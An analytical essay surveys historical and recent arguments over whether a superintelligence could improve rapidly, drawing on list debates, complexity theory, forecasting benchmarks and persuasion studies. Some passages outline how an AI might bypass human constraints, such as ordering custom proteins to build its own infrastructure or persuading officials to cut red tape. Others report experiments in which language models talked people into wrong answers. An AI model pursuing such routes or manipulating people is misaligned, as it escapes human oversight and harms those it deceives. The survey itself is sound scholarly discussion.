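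Finney (1998) imagined on the Extropians list that laboratories might produce new ideas far faster than society could absorb them. He called the result "social shear", with some people racing ahead while others hung back. Hanson answered that people had always had more ideas than they could implement, and that the rate at which they could absorb change had long limited economic growth. He thought a flood of new ideas would mostly add to the backlog, unless some of them were about how to implement the rest.

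All of these arguments are about speed. Slow institutions delay the benefits of intelligence but do not put a ceiling on them, and More did not claim otherwise. He expected progress to accelerate even more than people were used to.

### Benford's resistive term

Gregory Benford, a physicist and science fiction writer, commented that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". In physics, an equation may predict that a quantity becomes infinite because the equation leaves out friction. Benford counted glitches, power failures and the hostility of people left behind as the equivalent of friction. He thought a small group might take off beyond everyone else's view, but it would still have to protect its physical needs against "outraged humanity", and its physical power would depend on dealing with other people.

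Whether resistance prevents runaway growth depends on how fast the resistance grows as ability increases. Suppose ability, x, starts at 1 and grows at a rate of x², so that it becomes infinite after one unit of time. If resistance subtracts 0.01x³ from the rate, ability levels off at x = 100. If resistance subtracts only 0.5x, ability still becomes infinite, after about 1.4 units instead of one. Benford gave no reason to expect resistance to grow faster than x². Envy might grow with the gap between the group and everyone else, but power failures probably would not.

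Vinge agreed that nothing would become infinite. He disagreed with Benford only about the dependence on other people, because he thought the new minds would soon have their own infrastructure.

### How far ahead a small group could get

Sandberg approached the same problem through technology. New inventions help their owners get the next ones early, so a group in the lead may pull further ahead. But technology also spreads through trade, publication and teaching. By 1998 a sizeable share of Swedes had a mobile phone. They still called it a *yuppie-nalle*, a yuppie's teddy bear, from the days when almost only the rich had one. Sandberg's figures suggested that each new technology was spreading faster than the last.

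Sandberg also pointed out that as knowledge grows, a development project needs specialists from more fields. A small group will lack some of them, and hiring them makes the group larger. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely was somewhere between the population of a small nation and the whole world economy. He doubted that superintelligence would give its first owner unlimited power. The United States had been unable to stop other countries from developing nuclear weapons, and he expected any new technology to have competing groups working on it and early prototypes before it.

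Sandberg said that he had assumed little about ways of amplifying intelligence, and this weakens his estimate of the smallest group. A human group would have to be the size of a small nation because each person can master only one or two fields. A program that could learn any field and copy itself might supply all the specialists it needed. His point about competitors still holds, since they could copy their programs too.

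### Building its own infrastructure

Vinge's reply to Benford also challenges More's premise, because a mind with its own factories and power stations would not have to work at other people's pace. Participants usually cited nanotechnology to explain how it could get them quickly. They meant the molecular manufacturing that Drexler had proposed, in which tiny machines would assemble almost any product from individual molecules. Bostrom thought superintelligence and nanotechnology would each lead to the other fairly soon.

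Yudkowsky relied on nanotechnology most heavily. In September 1998 he predicted that the Singularity would come between one hour and one year after the first transhuman AI. He called his knowledge of such fast infrastructure an "amateur's grasp", and said Drexler had assured him it was possible.

More had already allowed for this, writing that physical changes would take time "unless full-blown nanotechnology and robotics appear before the superintelligence". The two sides therefore largely agreed about what nanotechnology would do if it existed. But the reply depends on a general-purpose molecular assembler, which nobody has yet built, and on a superintelligence developing one without the slow experiments that More described.

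Yudkowsky later suggested that an AI could begin with existing services. It could order custom proteins over the internet, which he said took 72 hours to arrive, and use them to build more advanced tools. If it needed a hundred rounds of design, each depending on the results of the last, the deliveries alone would take 300 days. That is fast by historical standards but much slower than an hour. The plan would also work only if custom proteins could lead to a general assembler.

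Bostrom's version depended less on nanotechnology. Without it, he wrote, the Earth would not become a giant computer within days, but important features of the world could still change radically in a very short time. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that a superintelligence could get past some obstacles by influencing the people in charge of them, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. This needs no new machinery, but it assumes that superior intelligence would make an AI much more persuasive.

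### Many copies at high speed

A machine might also matter without thinking more deeply than a person. Vinge gave the example of uploads, human minds copied into computers and then sped up. They would not become much greater "within themselves", he wrote, but to the outside world a form of superhumanity would exist. Hanson went further in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, arguing that machines with only human intelligence could cause a change more dramatic than the agricultural or industrial revolution. The article describes them packed into skyscrapers by the billion as the workers of the future.

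Hanson doubted that a single mind would improve itself explosively, but he still expected machines to transform the economy. It usually takes about two decades to raise and educate a worker, but a company could copy a trained program as soon as it had the hardware to run it.

Uploads do not exist either, but this reply does not depend on them. Ordinary software is easy to copy, and AI companies already run many copies of the same model at once. Vinge and Hanson lacked a program worth copying. More had conceded that millions of fast human-level minds working together would bring "impressively swift improvements", though not a radical discontinuity. His remaining objection was that they would all have to wait for the same experiments. That is a serious obstacle in medicine, but a much smaller one in mathematics or programming, where a computer can often check the result.

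### Whether a high IQ pays

Some list members suspected that extra intelligence stops being useful not far above the human average. In July 1999 one of them argued that tools such as spears and fire had brought people up to an IQ of 100 and no further, because an IQ of 130 or 150 would not make anyone better at using them. A member called Emlyn asked whether a hunter-gatherer would be worse off losing 40 IQ points or an arm. Emlyn leaned towards thinking the IQ points were the worse loss, since a clever person with one arm could still lead. Diana Harris then recommended a newspaper column by Marilyn vos Savant, famous for her very high IQ. By Harris's account, vos Savant wrote that people with fairly high intelligence gain little in the real world from having more.

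Emlyn's example is consistent with this, because falling from an IQ of 100 to 60 could ruin someone's life even if rising from 140 to 180 would hardly change it.

Later studies support both sides, depending on how success is measured. *The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability among Top Earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the test scores and later wages of about 59,000 Swedish men. Men with higher wages generally had higher scores, but above about €60,000 a year the scores levelled off, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Robertson, Smeets and colleagues, 2010) looked at achievement in science instead. Among children in the top 1% for mathematical ability at 13, those with the highest scores were more likely to earn doctorates in science and obtain patents.

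Wages are a poor measure of what intelligence can do, because not everyone uses it to get rich. In the symposium, Nielsen had made a similar point about power, noting that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. The Swedish result is evidence about who earns the most, but the list members were concerned with the ability to discover things, which patents and doctorates measure more closely.

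The argument came up again on LessWrong, where one member asked whether vos Savant would be proportionally more likely to destroy the world, if she tried, than someone with an IQ of 115. Another member thought this was the wrong comparison and asked whether a human would be more likely to do it than a dog. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that nobody can say whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but that he was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew, and that anyone who ignored this would make bad predictions about Mozart and the shrew.

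This answers the objection as Harris stated it. People's brains are so alike that comparing them reveals little about a mind as far above people as people are above dogs. But the comparison with dogs is a weak guide to what such a mind could do. People can destroy cities because they inherited thousands of years of language, tools and science, and a person raised without these would be little more dangerous than a dog. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer to compare power, the ability to change one's environment. They see no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people who use AI.

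### Szabo's case for specialised machines

In a 2011 blog post, Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar, gave an economic reason to doubt the value of general intelligence. He argued that modern economies depend on extreme specialisation, and that computers had taken over human abilities one at a time, first arithmetic and then tasks such as accounting and typesetting. Each went through its own period of very fast growth. If a general intelligence appeared, he wrote, specialised machines "would soundly beat it in the marketplace".

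Szabo supported this with a result about learning. A method that assumes nothing about its environment has to consider so many possible explanations that the time it needs can grow exponentially with the size of what it studies. For example, 40 yes-or-no features have about a trillion possible combinations, but a specialist who already knows that only ten of the features matter has to consider only 1,024. He argued that by the time anyone built a general machine, vast numbers of specialised programs would already be doing nearly all the useful work, and the machine would add very little.

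Programs also need a way to test candidate solutions. Szabo had worked with evolutionary algorithms, which produce many candidate designs and keep the best, and he said they succeeded only where a computer could simulate the problem accurately. By Szabo's count, the computer scientist John Koza had made about twenty useful inventions in twenty years with such methods, mostly in electronics, where simulation is easy.

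The writer Gwern Branwen objected in the comments that people are inefficient generalists too, but they use specialised tools very well, often by trying one and seeing whether it works. A general machine could do the same, and would only have to earn more than it cost to run. Szabo replied that people are really collections of specialised learning methods, and that a program built for one task will always do that task better. Even if Szabo was right, his reply does not answer Branwen's objection, because a general machine could use the specialised programs as tools.

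The market has since contradicted Szabo in one important respect. He had compared how well machines perform a given task but had left out how easily people can put them to work. The AI Futures Project contrasts two uses of AI in medicine. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool that only predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and it missed two thirds of the cases. Meanwhile, according to a study the group cites, 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT, a general system, to help with clinical decisions. Doctors could start using it without a committee, a contract or a training course.

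Specialisation is still useful, but much of it now involves building on general models. For example, companies that enter AI systems in forecasting contests combine general language models with their own software for finding news and weighing evidence.

### Forecasting near the human limit

Narayanan and Kapoor made the usefulness objection testable. They accepted that machines far surpass people at games such as chess, where most mistakes come from the player's own limitations. But they argued that in many other tasks most errors come from chance, so trained people are already close to the best possible performance. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

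Forecast scores illustrate the argument. A common scoring method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% will score 0.21 on average, which is the best possible average. A forecaster who says 65% will average 0.2125, which is only slightly worse.

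But that 70% may reflect what the forecaster knows rather than how much depends on chance. Suppose people give a 70% chance to many events, and 70% of them happen. A better-informed forecaster might see that two thirds of those events have a 95% chance of happening and the rest only 20%. The average is still 70%, but this forecaster would score 0.085. Even people whose probabilities are reliable could be a long way from the limit, and no one could tell from their record alone.

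Metaculus, a forecasting site, regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems, or bots. Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that the ten professionals beat the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question. Such a small difference could easily be luck. The earlier rounds were less close:

| Round | Bots' average score against professionals | Did the professionals clearly win? |
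|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument predicts a tie, but anyone who expects bots to overtake people also expects a tie along the way. The bots' score should stay near zero for many rounds if both teams have reached the limit, and rise clearly above zero if the bots are still improving. The score hardly changed between spring and summer 2026, which slightly suggests a limit, but two rounds are too few to tell.

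The individual results give some reason to think there is room for improvement. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. If those four are better than their colleagues, and not just luckier, then neither the other six nor the bots were at the limit. The professionals' lead in this ranking is also shrinking, from nine of the top ten places in the spring to six in the summer.

Other comparisons were about as close. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Several systems, including entries from Google DeepMind and xAI, were statistically level with them. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms. These questions often call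 for judgement about one-off events. But the superforecasters had last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would do on newer questions.

People took the first two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, called this a statistical tie because luck matters a great deal over about fifty questions. AI systems took the top two places in the next Cup, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Between the two contests, de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, withdrew his view of a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He has a stake in the matter because he has been working with Preseen, but the Metaculus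 scores show the same change.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. This is premature for forecasting, because they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, and a tie with a team of professionals is consistent with that. A clear win for the bots over several rounds would refute the prediction.

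### Persuasion

If More was right that a superintelligence has to work through people, its influence over them may matter more than its scientific ability. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested what makes AI persuasive by having 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and telling it which strategy to use made it up to 27% more so. Both had a larger effect than making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the listener. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

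This gives the usefulness objection some support, because larger models are usually more capable in general, and here size mattered less than special training. It also suggests that Szabo was partly right about specialisation. But the experiment did not find a ceiling. Training made the models more persuasive, so they had not been as persuasive as they could be. The researchers also measured changes of opinion, and it is easier to change a person's opinion than to get them to act against their own interests.

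A smaller study came closer to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, paid people for correct answers in a quiz while either another person or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. Claude succeeded more often than the human persuaders, even though they earned a bonus for succeeding, and the people it steered towards wrong answers earned less money. But the human persuaders were not trained, and people lost little by getting a few quiz answers wrong. The prediction is therefore more doubtful than the one about forecasting, but nobody has yet refuted it.

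### Adoption by 2026

In his 1998 response to Sandberg, Vinge predicted that new technologies would be so superior and so easy to install that people would have to adopt them, even where they had invested heavily in the old ones. Max More expected institutions to delay the change. Both have been partly right about AI, because individuals have adopted it much faster than organisations have changed.

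Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults had used AI that generates text or images by August 2024, within two years of its first mass-market release. But most people used it so little that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In December 2026, Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that about a quarter of American businesses were using AI, according to the Census Bureau's survey, and that use was rising gradually. The share was above 60% among computing and publishing companies. McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit.

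In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan compared this with the internet. Most office work now goes through it, which would have sounded crazy early on, but the change took decades and had only small effects on productivity. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, similarly criticise writers who treat advanced AI as a solvent that will dissolve human institutions.

The AI Futures Project answers that these averages matter less than what the boldest users do. Its forecast depends mainly on governments, armed forces and AI companies. The companies can use their models to speed up AI research without waiting for a hospital or a factory to reorganise. The group also doubts that hours of use are a good measure, since an official could get the figures for a national policy from an AI in a single session. This is a fair answer to the claim that slow adoption will keep AI from having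 large effects. It is a weaker answer to More, who was writing about the whole economy and whose superintelligence would need the cooperation of many cautious people.

Adoption figures for 2026 are also limited evidence about superintelligence, because they measure how quickly organisations have taken up systems that still make mistakes and need supervision. A system without those limitations might spread faster. But radiology suggests that ability may not be the only obstacle. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them. He has since withdrawn the prediction. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and Prospect reported that the clinic had hired 55% more radiologists since Hinton's prediction. Narayanan noted that radiologists did not seem to have kept their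 jobs because of any identified skill at which they outperform AI, and suggested that a job may be more than a collection of tasks.

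## Limits from the theory of computation, 1998 to 2011, and later proofs

A capable enough machine might find ways around slow institutions and long experiments, but not around a theorem. Some list members looked to the theory of computation for a ceiling that would apply to any mind on any hardware. They argued that a program cannot write another program more complex than itself, and that many useful problems are too hard for any mind to solve.

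### Complexity and serial numbers

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros and the first million digits of pi both have very low complexity because short programs can print them. A million coin tosses almost always have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program can record them in much less space than a list of the results.

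Programs are data, so one program can print another. Suppose program A prints program B. The shortest description of A, plus an instruction to run A, then also describes B, so the shortest description of B can be no longer than that. In symbols, K(B) ≤ K(A) + c, where K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description, and c is a small constant. If greater intelligence requires greater complexity, it seems that a self-improving program could become only slightly more intelligent than it was at the start.

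Matt Mahoney, a specialist in data compression, raised this objection on SL4 in June 2008. In *Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008), he asked whether anyone had a model of recursive self-improvement, meaning a simulated world in which programs make themselves more intelligent. He excluded models in which an outside judge picks the best of many random variants. In favour of such self-improvement, he noted that about 10^7 bits of genetic information produce a brain that can learn about 10^9 bits, so people should be able to understand their own design. Against it, he wrote that a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic (Kolmogorov) complexity.

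A week later, Peter de Blanc showed that this is false as stated, in a message that McCabe (2008) quoted in the same thread. He imagined a machine that builds a copy of itself with a model number one higher, and each copy does the same, forever. Only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first, and the series never repeats, so it must eventually reach one that is more complex. The builder of the earliest such machine was no more complex than the first, so it built something more complex than itself.

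This is compatible with the inequality, because each generation can add up to c bits and the additions can accumulate. But they accumulate very slowly, because a description of the nth machine needs only a description of the first and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. After a billion generations, the series has gained about 30 bits.

The example also shows that greater complexity doesn't always bring greater ability, since the billionth machine is more complex than the first but no better at anything. McCabe made the converse point that a billion PCs can do far more than one, although describing them takes little more than a description of one PC and the number of copies. He added that any real device takes in a huge amount of complex data from its surroundings, so a limit on closed programs would hardly matter in practice.

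### Why complexity is not ability

Yudkowsky explained the difference later that year in *Complexity and Intelligence*. He supposed that a program could simulate the whole universe from the laws of physics, which might take about 500 bits to write down. To print only the Earth, the program would also need directions for finding it, so the Earth has a higher Kolmogorov complexity than the universe that contains it. A short program might also simulate the evolution of 10^44 organisms and print the winner. The winner's body could be extremely intricate, but its Kolmogorov complexity would be no higher than that of the competition's rules. Making a few million random changes to the simulated organisms would raise the complexity enormously without improving them.

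AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing itself, is close to a real example. It started with the rules and a learning method. If its random choices come from a fixed formula, anyone can reproduce the trained program by running the starting program for the same number of steps. Training therefore adds almost nothing to the program's Kolmogorov complexity, although it turns a program that plays badly into one that no human can beat.

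Yudkowsky also considered a more technical version of the objection, based on the halting problem. No program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. A program that answers correctly for every program up to N bits long must itself have a complexity of at least about N bits. This might seem to imply that a closed program, which cannot become more complex, cannot become a better mathematician.

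He replied that a program may need to be complex to have an ability, but that making it more complex does not necessarily give it that ability. "Swallowing a bucket of random bits" would raise a program's complexity without helping it solve anything. The limit is also far above what real programs achieve. He conceded that a mind cut off from the world could not improve its mathematics without limit, but put the limit at the level of a vast civilisation that might develop inside a simulation started by a 400-bit program.

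Mahoney had used a related theorem on the AGI list, Shane Legg's proof that every prediction program fails on some sequences not much more complex than itself. Mahoney concluded that a program cannot predict a more complex successor, so self-improvement has to proceed by experiment. But a more complex machine can be easy to predict. De Blanc's billionth machine, for example, behaves just like the first, apart from the number it gives its copy. Even if programs must test their successors, this would slow self-improvement without putting a ceiling on it.

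After the thread, Yampolskiy (2015) repeated the original claim in a list of possible obstacles in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. He also reported a later proof by Mahoney that the complexity of the nth version of a self-improving program grows no faster than the logarithm of n, which is about as fast as de Blanc's serial numbers grow. Yampolskiy took this to mean that such a program could gain very little knowledge. That is true of facts about the outside world, since a sealed program cannot discover the height of Mount Everest, but it does not follow for skills such as chess or mathematics, which a program can improve by practising.

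### Recognising a better mind

Mahoney also listed the argument that a program able to reliably produce or test a more intelligent one would already be that intelligent. Yampolskiy turned this into a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem but rewrites itself into a program that can. The rewriting is then part of how the original program solves the problem, so the original could solve it after all.

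By this standard, a newborn baby can already do calculus, because she may grow up to learn it. Yudkowsky compared this kind of reasoning to the idea that Einstein's mother "must have been one heck of a physicist". Because the proof counts abilities a program may gain later as abilities it already has, it rules out improvement by definition and can't show how much more the program might do next year than it can do today.

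The difficulty of testing a more intelligent successor is more serious. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who later worked with Bostrom at Oxford, offered a toy model in which programs start with an artificial handicap and improve by removing it. Mahoney objected that the programs would have to tell whether their offspring still had the handicap, and that they could never surpass the original program without the handicap. Armstrong himself called the model crude. He thought he had shown that simple programs could improve themselves and that there were rough ways to measure intelligence above the human level, but he had not connected the two.

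The measures included winning an election and making a hit film. Mahoney pointed out that the judges here are large groups of people, who are collectively more intelligent than any one member, and asked how anyone could test for more intelligence than all of humanity has. He proposed tasks that are hard to do but easy to check, such as factoring a product of two random 1,000-digit primes, proving theorems, or writing a smaller program that prints a given copy of Wikipedia. Two versions of a program might also play chess to the death, but they might eventually solve chess and then could not improve further.

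He was still not satisfied, because "there are no provably hard problems". People call a problem hard when many of them have failed to solve it, so a program that solves it may be only slightly better than they are. He also thought that choosing hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them. This seems wrong for his own example of factoring, because multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody has found an easy way to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer.

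The mathematical results of 2026 show that a weak judge can test a much stronger mind in some subjects. The software that checks Lean proofs could not have found a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but it could confirm that each step of OpenAI's proof was valid. Mahoney had included machine-checked theorems among his tests. No comparable checker exists for political judgement or good taste, so a program designed to improve those abilities would still face the problem he raised.

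### Programs that ran out of steam

AI researchers used the term "bootstrap fallacy" for the idea that a machine could keep improving itself without limit. They considered it a fallacy because for fifty years every program built to improve itself had stalled at a disappointing level. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asked whether they were right to generalise from those programs to all possible ones.

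J. Storrs Hall, who wrote on AI and nanotechnology, first gave the case for the dictum. Chimpanzees learn a good deal, but they will never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee. Humans do not improve themselves explosively either. EURISKO and its predecessor AM came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted, but then stopped making progress. Any program that learns quickly must start with strong assumptions, which restrict what it can learn.

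He countered that evolution searches for new designs as those programs did, yet did not stop at single-celled life. He found science the most convincing example. Individual scientists have limited memories, die, and get stuck in their ways, but the scientific community has repeatedly replaced its basic ideas and kept learning. If people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them. He concluded that unlimited self-improvement is possible, although he suspected that the average person is just below the level at which it begins.

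Science is a good counterexample to the claim that every learning system must stall. But it has also grown by recruiting more people and collecting more data, so it does not show that one program could keep improving by rewriting its code. It also does not show that progress would be fast. Hall himself expected any takeoff to be slower than many people imagined, because it would need a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. He also endorsed the universality argument and expected machines to differ from people only in speed and capacity.

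### A highest possible score

Another theoretical result appears to contain a ceiling in its definition of intelligence. Legg and Marcus Hutter, who was then at the Australian National University, defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They scored a program π by adding up its results in every computable environment μ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V is how well the program does on average in that environment. K is Kolmogorov complexity, so simple environments count for more. The score lies between 0 and 1, and an ideal agent called AIXI gets the highest possible.

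In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) acknowledged that this would seem to rule out an intelligence explosion, but used games to explain why it might not. Noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy that a child can learn, and nobody can play more intelligently than that. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every possible line to the end, but no practical computer could do this. Programs can therefore keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it. They can also keep getting closer to AIXI, which no computer can run exactly.

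One can also infer little from a maximum score about how much room there is below it. Hutter pointed out that replacing a score I with 1/(1 − I) keeps every program in the same order. Scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 then become 10, 100 and 1,000, and the scale has no upper end. He thought the original scale was more natural for chess, but added that in a society of near-perfect agents, a tiny advantage might decide who survives, much as a split second decides a race.

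Whether there is a ceiling near the human level therefore depends on where humans fall on the scale. Hutter doubted that humans are close to the top and saw no good argument that they should be, though he could not rule it out. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also accepts that even an ideal reasoner would not know everything, but notes that an intelligence explosion might level off well below that ideal.

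### Nielsen's hard problem

In his 1998 comment for Hanson's symposium, Nielsen suggested that the theory of computation could show what even a superintelligence could not do. His example was a problem called Succinct Circuit Value.

A logic circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines 0s and 1s by a simple rule. Given the inputs, anyone can work out the output by going through the gates one at a time. In the succinct version of this problem, the solver gets only a short description of the circuit, which can be used to look up any gate by its number. If the numbers are 100 bits long, the description can cover 2^100 gates, or about 10^30, which is far too many to go through one at a time.

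Nielsen said mathematicians had proved that no efficient method exists, on a classical computer or a quantum one. "Efficient" here means running in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube.

He was right about classical computers. The proof starts with a program, D, that takes the text of any other program, runs that program on its own text for an exponentially large number of steps, and gives the opposite answer. Any program that always finishes within that number of steps must disagree with D about its own text, so no such program can solve the problem that D solves. Some problems therefore take exponential time. Succinct Circuit Value is at least as hard as any of them, because a fast way to solve it would give a fast way to solve them all.

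The quantum half of Nielsen's claim does not follow. *Open No More* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, mentions the relevant theorem. Anything a quantum computer can do in polynomial time, an ordinary computer can do with a polynomial amount of memory, though it may take much longer. His claim is therefore true if exponential time allows a computer to do more than polynomial memory does. Almost everyone expects that it does, but this has long been an open question. In 1998, no one had proved that even an ordinary computer with a supply of random numbers could not solve the problem efficiently.

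The classical result contradicts Mahoney's remark that there are no provably hard problems. But Mahoney needed problems whose answers are easy to check, and nobody has proved that any of those are hard. Such a proof would settle the P versus NP question.

### P versus NP, and an exchange of 2011

That question is whether P equals NP. P is the set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the set for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow gave the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a list of 300 names is easy, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying every group. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, so a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all.

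In 2011 two LessWrong members argued about what complexity theory implies for self-improving software, in a discussion under a post about the mathematical physicist John Baez. One of them thought the theory left little room for huge improvements in software. If P and NP differ, many practical problems have no efficient solution. The member also relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether any choice of values for n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. There are 2^n choices, and under the hypothesis every method takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero. The member argued that this would severely limit improvements in graph colouring and in the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through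 a set of cities. Such problems come up in designing computer hardware.

Approximate answers would not always help, because for some problems, methods from the 1970s already give the best guarantee possible unless P equals NP. Everyday calculations also seemed close to their limits. For example, the best known method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices took about n^2.4 steps, and no method can take fewer than about n², because a matrix has n² entries to read.

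The other member replied that these were the wrong problems. This member argued that intelligence is mostly induction, which means finding patterns in past data and using them to predict what comes next, and that existing programs were far from perfect at it. Even a small gap between the best existing performance and perfection could be misleading. Go players estimated that a perfect player would rank only two grades above the best human, but on a larger board the gap might be much wider. Intelligent agents also compete with one another, so their problems become harder as their rivals improve.

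This reply is correct that the difficulty of a fixed list of problems is separate from the value of being better than a competitor. But it does not show that better induction is achievable, and a self-improving program would still need to solve some of the listed problems.

### Branwen's replies

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, sets out the objection as a chain of premises. Most tasks that matter are computationally hard. Anyone can solve only small cases of a hard task, so the best mind can solve only slightly larger cases than others can. Slightly larger cases bring slightly larger rewards, which have small effects in the long run. More intelligent machines would therefore change little.

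Branwen quoted a version by the writer Ramez Naam, in which the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. A machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could do twice the work, so its successor would be √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That is only about 70% of the machine's own intelligence. But this assumes that each machine starts from nothing and has no more time than its builders had. A machine that worked on improving its own design would not produce something worse.

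Branwen rejected nearly every premise. Theorems about hard problems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and people often don't need an exact answer or a method that handles the worst case. Researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. A company can also change the problem, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor so that its robots don't need to see as well as people.

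Perfect play in chess provably takes exponential time, as Succinct Circuit Value does, if the board can be any size and no rule ends long games. Machines still beat every human because they only need to play better than their opponents. Aaronson, whom Branwen quoted, similarly argued that robots would only need better rules of thumb than people to take over the world, not an efficient way to solve every problem in NP.

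Branwen's argument that a machine could use thousands or millions of times as much computing power is weaker. If a task takes 2^n steps, a million times the computing power raises the largest solvable n by only about 20, for example from 50 to 70, which is the small advantage the objection predicts. His case therefore depends mostly on the fact that exact worst-case answers are rarely necessary.

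He also mentioned that researchers might be wrong about which problems are hard, since much of the theory rests on unproven conjectures.

### The refutation of October 2026

One of those conjectures was the Exponential Time Hypothesis. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted it, and Anthropic published a separate refutation the next day. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October with no human input, writing 14 million tokens, or word fragments. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean. Both methods count all the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether there is one.

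In 2^o(n), the exponent grows more slowly than n. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by Fortnow, gives OpenAI's bound for n variables as roughly 2 to the power of a constant times n log log n / √(log n). As n increases, this exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n, so it eventually falls below cn for any fixed positive c.

The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved at the same time. It implied that as the number of variables in each condition of the problem grew, no method could do much better than trying all 2^n choices. Researchers had used the two hypotheses to derive limits for many other problems. Those limits have lost their support, but Fortnow stressed that they may still be true.

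| Claim | Status on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps (Exponential Time Hypothesis) | False |
| The strong version of the hypothesis | False |
| Limits for other problems that depend on either hypothesis | Without support, though many may be true |
| The travelling salesman problem takes about 2^n steps | Still the best known method |
| P and NP differ | Open |
| Succinct Circuit Value has no efficient classical method | Proved |

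The travelling salesman problem is unaffected because translating a route through n cities into 3-SAT produces far more than n variables, and the extra variables cancel the gain. The new method does apply to a version of graph colouring in which the solver has to give each point in a network one of three colours so that no two linked points match. Three variables per point are enough, one for each colour, so the time is no longer exponential in the number of points. The LessWrong member's assumption was therefore false, but one of the main examples, the travelling salesman problem, still held.

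AI removed one support for the 2011 argument that October, but other results from the same month were consistent with the argument or strengthened it. OpenAI lowered the time for multiplying matrices to about n^2.25. For matrices with a million rows, that would take about a sixth as many steps as n^2.38 if all else were equal, which fits the member's view that there was some room left but not much. The member had also said that assumptions slightly stronger than P ≠ NP rule out better approximations for more problems. OpenAI proved one of these assumptions, the Unique Games Conjecture, so the limits that follow from it now depend only on P ≠ NP.

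### Faster in theory

A method can take less than exponential time and still be too slow to use. With 1,000 variables, trying every combination takes 2^1000 steps, or about 10^301. A method that needs 2^(n/log₂ n) steps for n variables, chosen here for simplicity and faster than OpenAI's, takes about 2^100, or 10^30. That is about 10^271 times fewer steps, but a computer that performed 10^18 steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to finish.

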